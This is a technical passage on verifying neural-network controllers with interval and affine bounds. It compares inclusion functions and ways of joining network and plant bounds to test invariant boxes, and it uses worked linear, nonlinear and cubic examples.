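Affine bounds avoid this kind of loss when every ReLU's input keeps one sign over the box, whatever the network's width and depth. Their errors come from ReLUs whose inputs change sign. Within a layer, the gap from each of these ReLUs is multiplied by the magnitude of the weight that follows it, and the results add up, so a wide layer with many such ReLUs can have a large total error even if every gap is small.

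Errors in one layer can cause further errors in later layers. Suppose that the true input of a ReLU in the second hidden layer lies in [0.1, 1.1]. The unit is always active, so it needs no approximation. But if errors in the first layer widen the computed interval to [−0.3, 1.5], the program has to assume that the input can change sign. With c = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the gap between the chord and the ReLU is as large as (0.81 − 0.36)/1.8 = 0.25. This gap widens the intervals in the next layer, where the inputs of more units may appear to change sign.

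### Current verifiers

Modern verifiers use affine bounds as a fast first step and then refine them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the components of the most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN. Besides the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, it includes β-CROWN, which splits a problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off and uses that information in each case. In the example with s = 1.6, it would be enough to treat y ≤ −1 and y ≥ −1 separately. The network is linear in each case, and the two ranges, [−0.5, −0.2] and [−0.5, 0.8], together give the exact range. Another component, GCP-CROWN, adds linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values. For small networks, the verifier can also use mixed-integer programming.

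Zhou, Chavez and colleagues present a more recent addition in *Clip-and-Verify*, which uses the linear bounds to discard parts of the input region that need no further checking. They report that it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions that prove a controlled system stable.

The competition, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks it first of 13 tools. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, which propagates zonotopes,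 came third.

SuperSimple, the entry closest to a single, unrefined affine bound, came ninth. It searches for a counterexample, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without dividing the problem into cases, and returns "unknown" if these fail. Its ranking probably understates how often simple affine bounds suffice, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN alone could prove. Agate, the only entry built on plain interval propagation with splitting of the input box, came last, but its developer attributes this partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

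Some of the benchmarks come from control, including one that requires a proof that a neural controller stabilises a planar quadrotor. This benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the equations. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests the verifiers. Every property in it is false and has a counterexample that ordinary searches have trouble finding, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. Such tests matter for invariant sets too, because a face test is only as reliable as the network bound it uses.

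### What plain intervals cannot prove

A network with loose interval bounds may have a counterpart that computes nearly the same function and has tight ones. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) examines how far this can go for classifiers that output a single number, whose sign is the predicted class. A classifier is *robust* around a point if the sign stays the same throughout an interval centred there, and *provably* robust if interval propagation can show it.

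The paper's first example is a network that is robust on the three intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. Interval propagation returns [−1, 1] for all three. This range contains both signs, so it doesn't prove robustness on any of them. The loss of precision becomes visible after the second linear layer, where the computed boxes for two of the intervals overlap although the true values do not.

A network with only two ReLUs has a similar defect:

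f(y) = 1 − relu(y) − relu(−y) = 1 − |y|.

The function f is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On [−1, 1], each ReLU has range [0, 1], and interval propagation gives [−1, 1] for f, while the true range is [0, 1]. On a smaller interval [−ε, ε], interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε. Interval propagation can therefore prove that f is positive on [−ε, ε] only for ε below 1/2, although f is positive there for every ε below 1.

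The main theorem of Mirman and colleagues shows that redesigning the network cannot entirely remove this defect. Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 have classes −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals around them do not overlap at any radius below 1. Yet for every ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture, interval propagation fails to prove the correct class for at least one of the points at some radius below 1.

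The proof starts with a network that is correct on all these intervals. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same value at several points, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points has a computed range containing that value. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has a computed range containing 0, even though the network is positive everywhere on that interval. For example, the computed range of f(y) = 1 − |y| on [−1/2, 1/2] is [0, 1].

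For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a stronger limit that applies even at a fixed radius. Suppose points are spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point. Let α be the radius of the interval around each point (here, α is not the slope of a line). For any α between 0 and 1, no network with one hidden layer is provably robust at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limit applies from 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and from 25 points at a radius of 0.1.

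Interval bounds fail here because a ReLU, once switched on, stays on. To zigzag between −1 and 1, the network has to reverse its slope at every point, a change of about 2 each time. If all the ReLUs switch on from left to right, the absolute values of the active slopes add up to about 2k after k turns. These slopes nearly cancel in the true function, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, so the computed range over an interval of radius α extends about 2kα to either side. The proof fails once 2kα exceeds 1. Letting some ReLUs switch on from right to left only delays the failure until there are more turns. A robust network with one hidden layer exists for any such set of points, so the limit comes from the method of proof.

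### Why these limits coexist with approximation theorems

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a theorem in 2020 that appears to support the opposite conclusion. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*: for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network whose computed interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

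The two results are compatible because the network in the approximation theorem depends on δ. Applied to 1 − |y|, the theorem gives a network whose computed minimum on [−ε, ε] is at least 1 − ε − δ, so interval propagation proves the correct sign for every radius below 1 − δ. A smaller δ extends this range closer to 1 but requires another network. The three-point theorem rules out only a single network that works for all radii below 1. The limit for one hidden layer doesn't contradict the approximation theorem either, since later work showed that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation.

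Hwang and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks that compute with floating-point numbers, as real software does. For any target function rounded to such numbers, and for most activation functions in use, some network has interval bounds that exactly match the target's minimum and maximum. The three-point argument does not apply here because a function on a finite list of numbers can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

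None of these theorems determines whether a box will pass the face test for a given controller. The impossibility results show that an error must occur on some interval, but not that the error is large or occurs on a face of that box. The face test also requires less than the three-point theorem does, because it has to succeed on only one box and can do so despite some error if all the margins are positive.

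The approximation theorems suggest that a different controller, close to the original, could have tight interval bounds, but finding one can be difficult. Hwang and colleagues note that the construction for real numbers uses very large weights, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into a form suited to interval analysis is NP-hard.

The impossibility results also apply only to plain interval propagation. Affine bounds can handle the three points with the same two-ReLU network, f(y) = 1 − |y|. On [−s, s], the chords of the two ReLUs are (s + y)/2 and (s − y)/2. Subtracting both from 1 gives a lower bound of 1 − s, which is the exact minimum and is positive for every s below 1. Within a radius of 1 around −2 and 2, neither ReLU's input changes sign, so the bounds are exact there too.

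## Bounding the plant and the controller together

The face test needs a bound on x' = f(x, N(x), w), but a verifier bounds only the network N. The plant's formula f needs its own inclusion function, and how the network's bound enters that function can determine whether an invariant box passes the test, even when the plant and the controller are both linear.

### Inclusion functions that use derivatives

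The natural inclusion function evaluates a formula as it is written. Alefeld (1990), in *Enclosure Methods*, gives an example in which the error has a simple formula. On the interval [1/2 − r, 1/2 + r], with r at most 1/2, the function g(x) = x − x² has the range [1/4 − r², 1/4]. Interval arithmetic, with x² written as x · x, returns

[1/4 − 2r − r², 1/4 + 2r − r²].

The upper bound is too high by 2r − r² because interval arithmetic lets the first occurrence of x be large while the other two are small.

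The *centred* inclusion function avoids most of this error by using the derivative. Choose a centre c in the box X, usually the midpoint, and find an interval J(X) that contains every value of the derivative on X. By the mean value theorem,

g(x) ∈ g(c) + J(X)(X − c).

If g has several inputs and outputs, J(X) is a matrix with one interval for each partial derivative, that is, an interval version of the Jacobian matrix. Programs usually obtain it by applying natural interval arithmetic to the formulas for the derivatives. In Alefeld's example, the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−2r, 2r] and x − c lies in [−r, r], so

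g(x) ∈ 1/4 + [−2r², 2r²].

The upper limit is now too high by 2r². For r = 0.1, the natural bound overshoots by 0.19 and the centred one by 0.02.

Jafarpour and colleagues propose a *cornered* inclusion function, which expands g around a corner of the box instead of its midpoint. Let a and b be the lower and upper limits of the box. Measured from the corner a, each coordinate can only increase, by at most b − a. A positive derivative can then only raise g, and a negative one can only lower it. Hence

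g(a) + J_low⁻ (b − a) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(a) + J_high⁺ (b − a),

where J_low and J_high are the lower and upper limits of J(X). The superscript + means that negative entries become zero, and the superscript − means that positive entries do. Every other corner gives a similar bound.

Expanding around corners works best for functions that only increase or only decrease in each variable. On [−1, 1], the derivative of x³ lies in [0, 3]. Expanding around −1 gives [−1, 5], and expanding around 1 gives [−5, 1]. Both contain the true range, so their overlap, [−1, 1], does too, and here it is exact. Expanding around the centre gives a looser bound, [−3, 3]. For x² on the same interval, the centred bound, [−2, 2], is tighter than the bound from either corner, [−3, 5]. Interval squaring, which accounts for the fact that a square is never negative, gives the exact range, [0, 1].

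The *mixed* versions tighten the derivative bounds by moving from c to x one coordinate at a time. While coordinate i changes, the coordinates after it are still at their central values, so the program only has to bound the derivative over part of the box:

g(x) ∈ g(c) + Σᵢ Jᵢ(X₁, …, Xᵢ, cᵢ₊₁, …, cₙ)(Xᵢ − cᵢ),

where Jᵢ is column i of the Jacobian. The point c can be the midpoint or a corner. Jafarpour and colleagues prove for the cornered form that mixing never loosens the bound.

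### A comparison without an overall winner

Jafarpour and colleagues compare five inclusion functions on

g(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)², x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂),

with both inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives their results, with the exact ranges added for comparison. The cornered rows combine the bounds from all four corners.

| Inclusion function | (x₁ + x₂)² | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | Time in microseconds |
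|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] | |
| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] | 1.9 |
| Centred | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] | 16 |
| Mixed centred | [−0.06, 0.06] | [−0.22, 0.22] | 84 |
| Cornered | [−0.12, 0.16] | [−0.18, 0.22] | 62 |
| Mixed cornered | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.18, 0.22] | 228 |

(One published figure seems to be wrong. For the first output, the mixed cornered formula gives an upper limit of 0.12, not 0.08. This does not affect the comparison.)

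The natural bound is exact for the first output because each variable occurs once in (x₁ + x₂)². The methods that use derivatives give loose bounds there. Both partial derivatives equal 2(x₁ + x₂), which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4], so these methods must allow for g rising or falling in every direction.

Each variable occurs twice in the second output. The natural lower limit, −0.22, combines x₁ = x₂ = −0.1 in the sum with inputs of opposite sign in the product. The partial derivatives, 1 + 2x₂ and 1 + 2x₁, both lie in [0.8, 1.2], so the function increases in both variables and the corners give its exact range.

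Mixing also tightens the bound on the second output. The plain centred bound multiplies [0.8, 1.2] by [−0.1, 0.1] twice and adds the results, giving ±0.24. The mixed version keeps x₂ at 0 while x₁ changes, so the first derivative is exactly 1 and its term contributes ±0.1 instead of ±0.12.

If x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ were a rate of change on an upper face, only its upper limit would matter, and the natural and cornered bounds both give that limit exactly, as 0.22. The cornered bound would be tighter by 0.04 on a lower face, where the lower limit matters instead.

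A program can use both methods and intersect their bounds. If two intervals both contain every true value, so does their intersection, which runs from the larger of the two lower limits to the smaller of the two upper limits. Intersecting the natural and cornered bounds gives the exact range of both outputs in the table. On each face, the bounding error of the intersection is the smaller of the two bounding errors, so a face that passes with either method also passes with the intersection. A box can therefore pass even when neither method certifies it alone, as long as every face passes with at least one of them.

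The only drawback is the longer computing time. In this comparison, the mixed cornered bound took more than a hundred times as long as the natural one, though still less than a quarter of a millisecond. The ratios depend heavily on the software. On a similar example in *immrax*, which compiles the inclusion functions before running them, Harapanahalli and colleagues measured 48 microseconds for the natural bound, 86 for the centred one and 69 for the mixed centred one. The mixed centred bound was faster than the centred one because derivatives evaluated at fixed central values need less interval arithmetic.

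### How fast the excess width shrinks

The *convergence rate* of an inclusion function describes how its overestimation depends on the size of the box. Let w be the width of the box along its longest side. The rate is the largest exponent q for which

computed width − true width ≤ β w^q

holds with a single constant β, for all boxes in a bounded region. The minimal inclusion function has no excess width, so its rate is infinite. Jafarpour and colleagues cite the standard results for the others: in general, the rate is 1 for natural inclusion functions and 2 for Jacobian-based ones. Halving the box thus halves the guaranteed limit on the excess width of a natural bound, and divides the limit for a Jacobian-based bound by four.

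In Alefeld's example, the natural interval for x − x² has width 4r and the true range has width r², so the excess is 4r − r², which shrinks linearly as r goes to zero. The centred interval has width 4r², so its excess is 3r², which shrinks quadratically.

If the derivative were constant and equal to J(c), the centred bound would be g(c) + J(c)(X − c). Each coordinate occurs once in this formula, so interval arithmetic computes its range exactly. All the looseness therefore comes from the variation of the derivative over the box, which shrinks in proportion to w if the derivative is smooth enough. The centred bound multiplies this variation by X − c, which also shrinks in proportion to w, so the looseness shrinks in proportion to w². According to Alefeld, Moore introduced the centred form in 1966 and conjectured that it converges quadratically, and Hansen proved this in 1969.

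Higher rates are possible but take more computation. One method replaces the function with a polynomial that matches it at chosen points, computes the exact range of the polynomial, and adds an interval for the remainder. A polynomial of degree k gives a rate of k + 1. Alefeld warns that only small degrees are practical, because finding the exact range quickly becomes difficult as the degree grows.

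At a rate of 1, the excess of a natural bound can remain a fixed multiple of the true range however small the box is, because the true range of a smooth function also shrinks at least in proportion to w. This happened with the two-ReLU network N(y) under interval propagation.

However, the rates do not determine which bound is tighter on a particular box. Goldsztejn (2012) notes that the advantage of the centred form applies to small enough intervals, and even there a natural bound can be tighter. For x² on [−r, r], interval squaring is exact for every r, while the centred bound is always [−2r², 2r²]. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ on a box of half-width r, the natural lower limit is too low by 4r² and the centred one by 6r². Both errors shrink quadratically here because the natural bound is loose only in the product term, which is of size r².

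Jacobian-based bounds require a derivative, but a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks. These bounds therefore apply to the plant, which is smooth in the examples here. For the network, affine bounds from a verifier replace the derivative.

### Three ways to join the network to the plant

The simplest method computes the range of the network's output over the whole box, then requires that the plant stay in the box for every command in that range. Jafarpour and colleagues call this the naive input-output approach and name NNV as a tool that uses it. It is fast and works with any plant and any verifier. But it also applies the command that the controller would give at one end of the box to states at the other end, where that command can push the state in the wrong direction.

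The *interconnection-based* approach bounds the command separately on each face. For the upper face Uᵢ, the program computes the network's range on Uᵢ and puts it into the plant's inclusion function, together with Uᵢ and the range of the disturbance. The network and the plant now use the same value of coordinate i, but they can still use different values of the other coordinates. The cancelling network N(x) = −2x₂ failed the test on x₁ = 1 because the bound combined x₂ = 1 in the plant with x₂ = −1 in the network.

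Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed a version of this approach with a decomposition function for the plant. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, applied it to controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every moment to keep a system safe. Such controllers can trap the system at unwanted resting points, so the researchers want to predict its motion while it is running. They train a network to imitate the optimiser, which gives a closed loop of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)N(x). To bound the motion, they add a bound on f(x) to a bound on g(x)N(x), which loses any cancellation between the two terms.

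The *interaction-based* approach keeps the affine bound on the network as a function of the state and combines it with the plant's derivatives before computing any numerical limits. Let u_c = N(c), and choose a central disturbance w_c. A centred bound on the plant is

f(x, u, w) ∈ f(c, u_c, w_c) + J_x(x − c) + J_u(u − u_c) + J_w(w − w_c),

where J_x, J_u and J_w contain the plant's partial derivatives with respect to the state, the command and the disturbance. Suppose the lower and upper affine bounds on the network have the same slope C, so that N(x) = Cx + d for some offset d between d_low and d_high. Substituting this for u and collecting the terms in x − c gives

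x' ∈ f(c, u_c, w_c) + (J_x + J_u C)(X − c) + J_u(Cc + [d_low, d_high] − u_c) + J_w(W − w_c),

where W is the range of the disturbance. The closed-loop formula in the forward-invariance paper by Harapanahalli and colleagues is an algebraically equal arrangement of this one.

The important step is to add J_x and J_u C before multiplying by the width of the box, so that they can cancel. J_x describes how the state affects the motion directly, and J_u C describes how it does so through the controller. Jafarpour and colleagues use the cornered form of the plant bound instead, which also allows the two affine bounds to have different slopes. If u_c is the lowest possible command, u − u_c is never negative, so the sign of each entry of J_u determines whether the program needs the upper or the lower affine bound.

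The cancelling network is a good test of the method. Written with two ReLUs, it is

N(x) = relu(−2x₂) − relu(2x₂),

and both ReLUs have their kink at the centre of the box. For x₂ between −1 and 1, the chord of the first ReLU is 1 − x₂, and the lower line of the second is 2αx₂, with any α between 0 and 1. The upper affine bound is therefore

N(x) ≤ 1 − (1 + 2α)x₂.

On the face x₁ = 1, the interaction-based approach adds this to −1 + 2x₂ and obtains

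x₁' ≤ (1 − 2α)x₂ ≤ |1 − 2α|.

With α = 1/2, the computed limit is 0. By symmetry the face x₁ = −1 passes too, and so does the whole box. The interconnection-based limit was 3, even with the exact range of the network.

Setting α = 0 gives the tightest upper bound on the network's output, 1 − x₂ ≤ 2, where 2 is the exact maximum. But with α = 0 the computed bound on x₁' is 1, and the face fails. A search for good slopes, such as the one in α-CROWN, should therefore optimise the bound on the closed loop's rate of change instead of the bound on the network's output.

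### Signed parts of a linear plant

For a linear plant x' = Ax + Bu, the difference between the last two approaches comes down to the order of two operations. Suppose the controller is also linear, u = Kx, and the verifier bounds it exactly. Over a box with lower limits a and upper limits b, the largest value of Mx for a matrix M is

M⁺b + M⁻a,

because each positive entry is multiplied by an upper limit and each negative entry by a lower one. The interconnection-based approach splits A and BK into signed parts separately, so its upper limit is

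(A⁺ + (BK)⁺)b + (A⁻ + (BK)⁻)a.

The interaction-based approach adds first and splits afterwards:

(A + BK)⁺b + (A + BK)⁻a.

On the upper face Uᵢ, both formulas use aᵢ = bᵢ, since coordinate i has a single value there.

The two results differ only where an entry of A and the corresponding entry of BK have opposite signs. For a box centred at the origin with half-widths ξⱼ, entries p and q that multiply the same coordinate contribute (|p| + |q|)ξⱼ to the interconnection-based limit and |p + q|ξⱼ to the other. If the signs are opposite, the difference is twice the smaller of |p| and |q|. The bounding error of the interconnection-based approach on face i is therefore

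eᵢ = 2 Σⱼ min(|Aᵢⱼ|, |(BK)ᵢⱼ|) ξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the coordinates j other than i for which the two entries have opposite signs. The interaction-based approach has no bounding error in this case. For the cancelling network, the entries are 2 and −2 and the half-width is 1, which gives the error of 4 found earlier.

This error grows with the cancellation between controller and plant, which designers often want. A controller that counteracts the coupling between two coordinates has entries opposite in sign to the plant's, but the interconnection-based bound treats both as if they could push outward at the same time.

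A real network is not exactly linear on the box, so its affine bound has a slope C in place of K and an offset between d_low and d_high. The offset adds the same amount to both limits. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant and the same affine bound on the network, the interaction-based approach never gives a wider result than the interconnection-based one. This may not hold without the shared bound, because the interconnection-based approach can also use network ranges that do not come from an affine bound and may be tighter. They also note that for linear plants their interaction-based method coincides with a formula from ReachLP, an earlier tool for such systems. Their contribution is the extension to nonlinear plants.

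### The three approaches on one example

Jafarpour and colleagues compare the approaches on the two-state system that served to introduce the embedding system, this time without a disturbance. In matrix form,

A = [−2 1; 1 −2], B = [0; 1], K = [−3 −3],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The second row of the plant reads x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The candidate boxes are centred at the origin and have half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂. Because of the symmetry, it is enough to check the two upper faces.

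The command does not appear in the equation for x₁', so all three approaches give the same bound on the face x₁ = ξ₁. The largest value of x₁' there is −2ξ₁ + ξ₂, so the face passes when ξ₁/ξ₂ is at least 1/2. The bounds differ on the face x₂ = ξ₂.

**The control as an adversary.** Over the whole box, the command can be as large as 3ξ₁ + 3ξ₂. The limit on the face is

x₂' ≤ ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ + 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ + ξ₂,

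which is positive for every box, so this approach certifies none. A better inclusion function would not help. At the state (0, ξ₂), the real controller gives the command −3ξ₂, but an adversary can choose 3ξ₂, since the controller gives that command at (0, −ξ₂), which is also in the box. Then x₂' = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, and the state really does leave the box. The plant would do better in this analysis with no controller at all: with u = 0, every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 1/2 and 2 is invariant.

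**Interconnection-based.** On the face x₂ = ξ₂, the command is −3x₁ − 3ξ₂, which is at most 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂. The limit is now

x₂' ≤ ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂.

The face passes the check when ξ₁/ξ₂ is at most 5/4, so the approach certifies the boxes with ratios from 1/2 to 5/4. Boxes with ratios between 5/4 and 2 are invariant with and without the controller, yet they fail the check.

**Interaction-based.** Adding A and BK first gives x₂' = −2x₁ − 5x₂, and on the face

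x₂' ≤ 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂.

This limit is exact. The approach certifies all ratios from 1/2 to 5/2, and every box outside that range really fails to be invariant.

The box with half-widths 2 and 1 has a ratio of 2, so it is invariant, but the interconnection-based check rejects it. On its upper face x₂ = 1, the true rate is x₂' = −2x₁ − 5. This is largest at x₁ = −2, where it equals 4 − 5 = −1, so every state on the face moves inward at a speed of at least 1. The interconnection-based calculation is

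x₂' ≤ 2 − 2 + 3 = 3.

The first 2 is the maximum of the plant's term x₁, which occurs at x₁ = 2. The 3 is the maximum of the command −3x₁ − 3 on the face, which occurs at x₁ = −2, so no state attains both maxima.

| Approach | Command used on the face x₂ = 1 | Computed limit of x₂' | Bounding error | Certified ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | [−9, 9] | 9 | 10 | none |
| Interconnection-based | [−9, 3] | 3 | 4 | 1/2 to 5/4 |
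| Interaction-based | −3x₁ − 3 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 to 5/2 |

Shrinking the box tightens the bounds but does not fix this failure. If the half-widths are 2s and s, the margin on the face x₂ = s is s and the interconnection-based error is 4s, so the computed limit is 3s. The box with half-widths 0.002 and 0.001 therefore fails just as the original one does. The error shrinks at rate 1, as is typical of natural bounds, but the margin shrinks at the same rate because the closed loop is linear and has no disturbance.

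Changing the proportions of the box can help, because the error, 2ξ₁, and the margin, 5ξ₂ − 2ξ₁, depend differently on the half-widths. When both half-widths are 1, the error is 2 and the margin is 3, so the face passes. Splitting the face x₂ = 1 into pieces also helps, because it narrows the range of x₁ in each calculation without moving the face closer to the origin.

### A nonlinear plant

A small change to the example shows how the approaches behave when the plant is not linear. Keep x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂, but let x₂' = sin(x₁) + u, with the controller u = −2x₁ − 2x₂. Take a square box of half-width s, with s at most 1. The faces for x₁ pass with a margin of s. On the face x₂ = s, the true rate is

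x₂' = sin(x₁) − 2x₁ − 2s,

which is largest at x₁ = −s, where it equals −sin(s). The margin is therefore sin(s), and the box is invariant.

The interconnection-based approach bounds sin(x₁) by sin(s) and the command by 2s − 2s = 0. Its computed limit is sin(s), so its error is 2 sin(s), twice the margin, and the face fails for every s. The interaction-based approach uses the derivative of the sine, which lies between cos(s) and 1 on the box. Adding the controller's slope of −2 gives a combined slope between cos(s) − 2 and −1. The computed limit is (2 − cos(s))s − 2s = −s cos(s), which is negative, so the face passes.

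| Half-width s | Margin | Interconnection-based error | Interaction-based error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.683 | 0.301 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

Each halving of the box's width roughly halves both the interconnection-based error and the margin. It cuts the interaction-based error by a factor of more than 7. A rate of 2 guarantees only a factor of 4, but the error falls faster here because the slope of the sine hardly changes near zero.

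The network in this example is linear, which makes the interaction-based approach look better than it does in general. If a ReLU's kink runs through the middle of the box, the gap between the ReLU and its chord shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, and so does the offset between the affine bounds. The closed-loop bound is then no longer guaranteed to converge quadratically, however smooth the plant is. This problem affects the cancelling network. With α = 1/2 and a square box of half-width s, its error on the face x₁ = s is s, which equals the margin at every box size.

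For nonlinear plants, neither approach is always tighter. The interaction-based bound loosens when the plant's derivatives vary a lot over the box. Jafarpour and colleagues observed this in a bicycle model experiment, where the bound's advantage disappeared over longer periods. The interconnection-based bound can use whichever inclusion function best suits the plant's formula, and works even for plants that aren't differentiable.

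The interconnection-based approach is also faster, especially on large systems. Jafarpour and colleagues used both approaches to bound the motion of vehicle platoons over 1.5 seconds of simulated time. For a single vehicle with four states, the interconnection-based approach took 0.30 seconds and the interaction-based approach took 0.64 seconds. For 50 vehicles with 200 states in total, they took 2.4 and 46 seconds, respectively.

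## Box size and the failure of true invariant sets

Shrinking a box reduces the bounding errors on its faces, but it also reduces the margins, because motion slows near an equilibrium (a state where all the rates of change are zero). Whether the box passes depends on whether the errors or the margins shrink faster. In the linear example above, both shrank at the same rate, and the box failed at every size. With a nonlinear plant, a small box can pass while a larger one fails, even when the larger one is well below the size at which the box stops being invariant.

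### A cubic example

Consider the closed loop

x₁' = −1.25x₁ − x₂³ + N(x₂), x₂' = −x₂,

with the network N(x₂) = relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂), which returns its input unchanged. The origin is an equilibrium, and the candidate invariant sets are squares centred there, with half-width s.

On the faces x₂ = s and x₂ = −s, the state moves inward at speed s, and interval arithmetic computes this speed exactly. The other two faces mirror each other, since changing the signs of both coordinates changes the signs of both rates. This leaves the face x₁ = s, where

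x₁' = −1.25s + x₂ − x₂³.

By Nagumo's condition, the square is invariant if x₂ − x₂³ is at most 1.25s for every x₂ between −s and s.

- For x₂ ≥ 0, the expression is at most x₂, which is at most s, so the condition holds for every s.
- For x₂ < 0, write x₂ = −y. The expression becomes y(y² − 1), which is never positive if s ≤ 1. If s > 1, its maximum is s(s² − 1), at y = s. This is at most 1.25s exactly when s² ≤ 2.25.

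The square is therefore invariant for every s up to 1.5. For larger s, x₁' = s³ − 2.25s is positive at the corner (s, −s), so a trajectory starting there leaves the square.

### Two bounds on the same face

Natural interval arithmetic bounds the network's output by [−s, s] and the cubic term by [−s³, s³]. Both ranges are exact. Adding their upper limits to −1.25s gives a computed outward speed of

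s³ + s − 1.25s = s³ − 0.25s.

The face passes if s + s³ ≤ 1.25s, which means s ≤ 0.5. The bound is loose because the network's output is largest at x₂ = s, while −x₂³ is largest at x₂ = −s.

A Jacobian-based bound centred at x₂ = 0 bounds the two terms together. Suppose the program can use the identity N(x₂) = x₂. The derivative of x₂ − x₂³ is 1 − 3x₂², which lies between 1 − 3s² and 1 on the face. Multiplying this interval by [−s, s] gives an upper limit of s or (3s² − 1)s, whichever is larger. Up to s = 0.816, the limit is s and the computed outward speed is −0.25s. For larger squares, the speed is 3s³ − 2.25s, which reaches zero at s = √0.75 ≈ 0.866.

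| Half-width s | True worst outward speed | Natural bound | Jacobian-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.078 | −0.047 | −0.063 |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.75 | −0.553 | 0.234 | −0.188 |
| 1 | −0.865 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1.25 | −0.859 | 1.641 | 3.047 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.000 | 6.750 |

The largest square that the natural bound certifies has a ninth of the area of the largest invariant square, and the Jacobian-based bound raises this to a third. The margin does not predict the failures. It more than doubles between s = 0.5 and s = 0.75, yet the natural bound certifies the first square and not the second. At s = 1, every state on the face moves inward at a speed of at least 0.865, but the natural bound allows an outward speed of 0.75, an error of about 1.6.

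The two bounds agree at s = 1, but for larger squares the Jacobian-based bound is looser, even though it is more sophisticated. It multiplies the steepest slope on the face by the full distance from the centre, although the slope is that steep only near the corners.

### Margin and error near an equilibrium

The following estimate is a derivation from the convergence rates of the bounds, not a published theorem about the face test. Place the equilibrium at the origin and consider boxes with fixed proportions, whose half-widths are sξᵢ. If the closed loop is smooth there, its motion near the equilibrium is approximately linear, x' = Mx. The smallest inward speed of the linear motion on the faces for coordinate i is μᵢs, where

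μᵢ = −Mᵢᵢξᵢ − Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|ξⱼ,

and the sum runs over the other coordinates. If every μᵢ is positive, the linearised motion points strictly into the box, and the margin on each face is about μs, with that face's own value of μ. In the cubic example, μ is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Stability alone does not make the μᵢ positive. For the vehicle with p' = v, the position's Mᵢᵢ is 0, so its μᵢ is negative. Shrinking the box cannot fix this, because the box has the wrong shape.

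Now compare the margin with the bounding error. A convergence rate of 1 limits the error to some multiple Ls of the box's size, and a rate of 2 limits it to Ks². (K is a number here, not the controller's gain matrix. The rates limit the excess width of the whole interval, so they also limit the excess at its outward end.)

With a first-order error, the test compares Ls with μs, so the box size s cancels. If the error equals Ls and L exceeds μ, the face fails the test at every box size, as in the linear example.

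With a second-order error, the face passes if Ks² ≤ μs, which means

s ≤ μ/K.

Every small enough box then passes. If a box of size s has an error of exactly Ks² and a margin of exactly μs, it fails whenever s is larger than μ/K, even though it is invariant.

Bounds that converge as the box shrinks can therefore still fail to certify an invariant set. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) proves that CROWN's bounds on a ReLU network converge. The proof encloses them in the bounds of a looser interval method whose output width shrinks at least in proportion to the box width. This guarantees only a first-order error, and the margin shrinks at the same rate.

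A similar difficulty arises with Lyapunov functions. To prove stability in discrete time, a program has to show that the function decreases at every step from every state in a region except the equilibrium. The change is zero at the equilibrium and tiny nearby, so even a very small bounding error can make the proof fail. Li and colleagues therefore allow the computed change to be slightly positive, up to 10⁻⁶ in their example code. The face test needs no such tolerance if the error is second order, because the faces lie away from the equilibrium.

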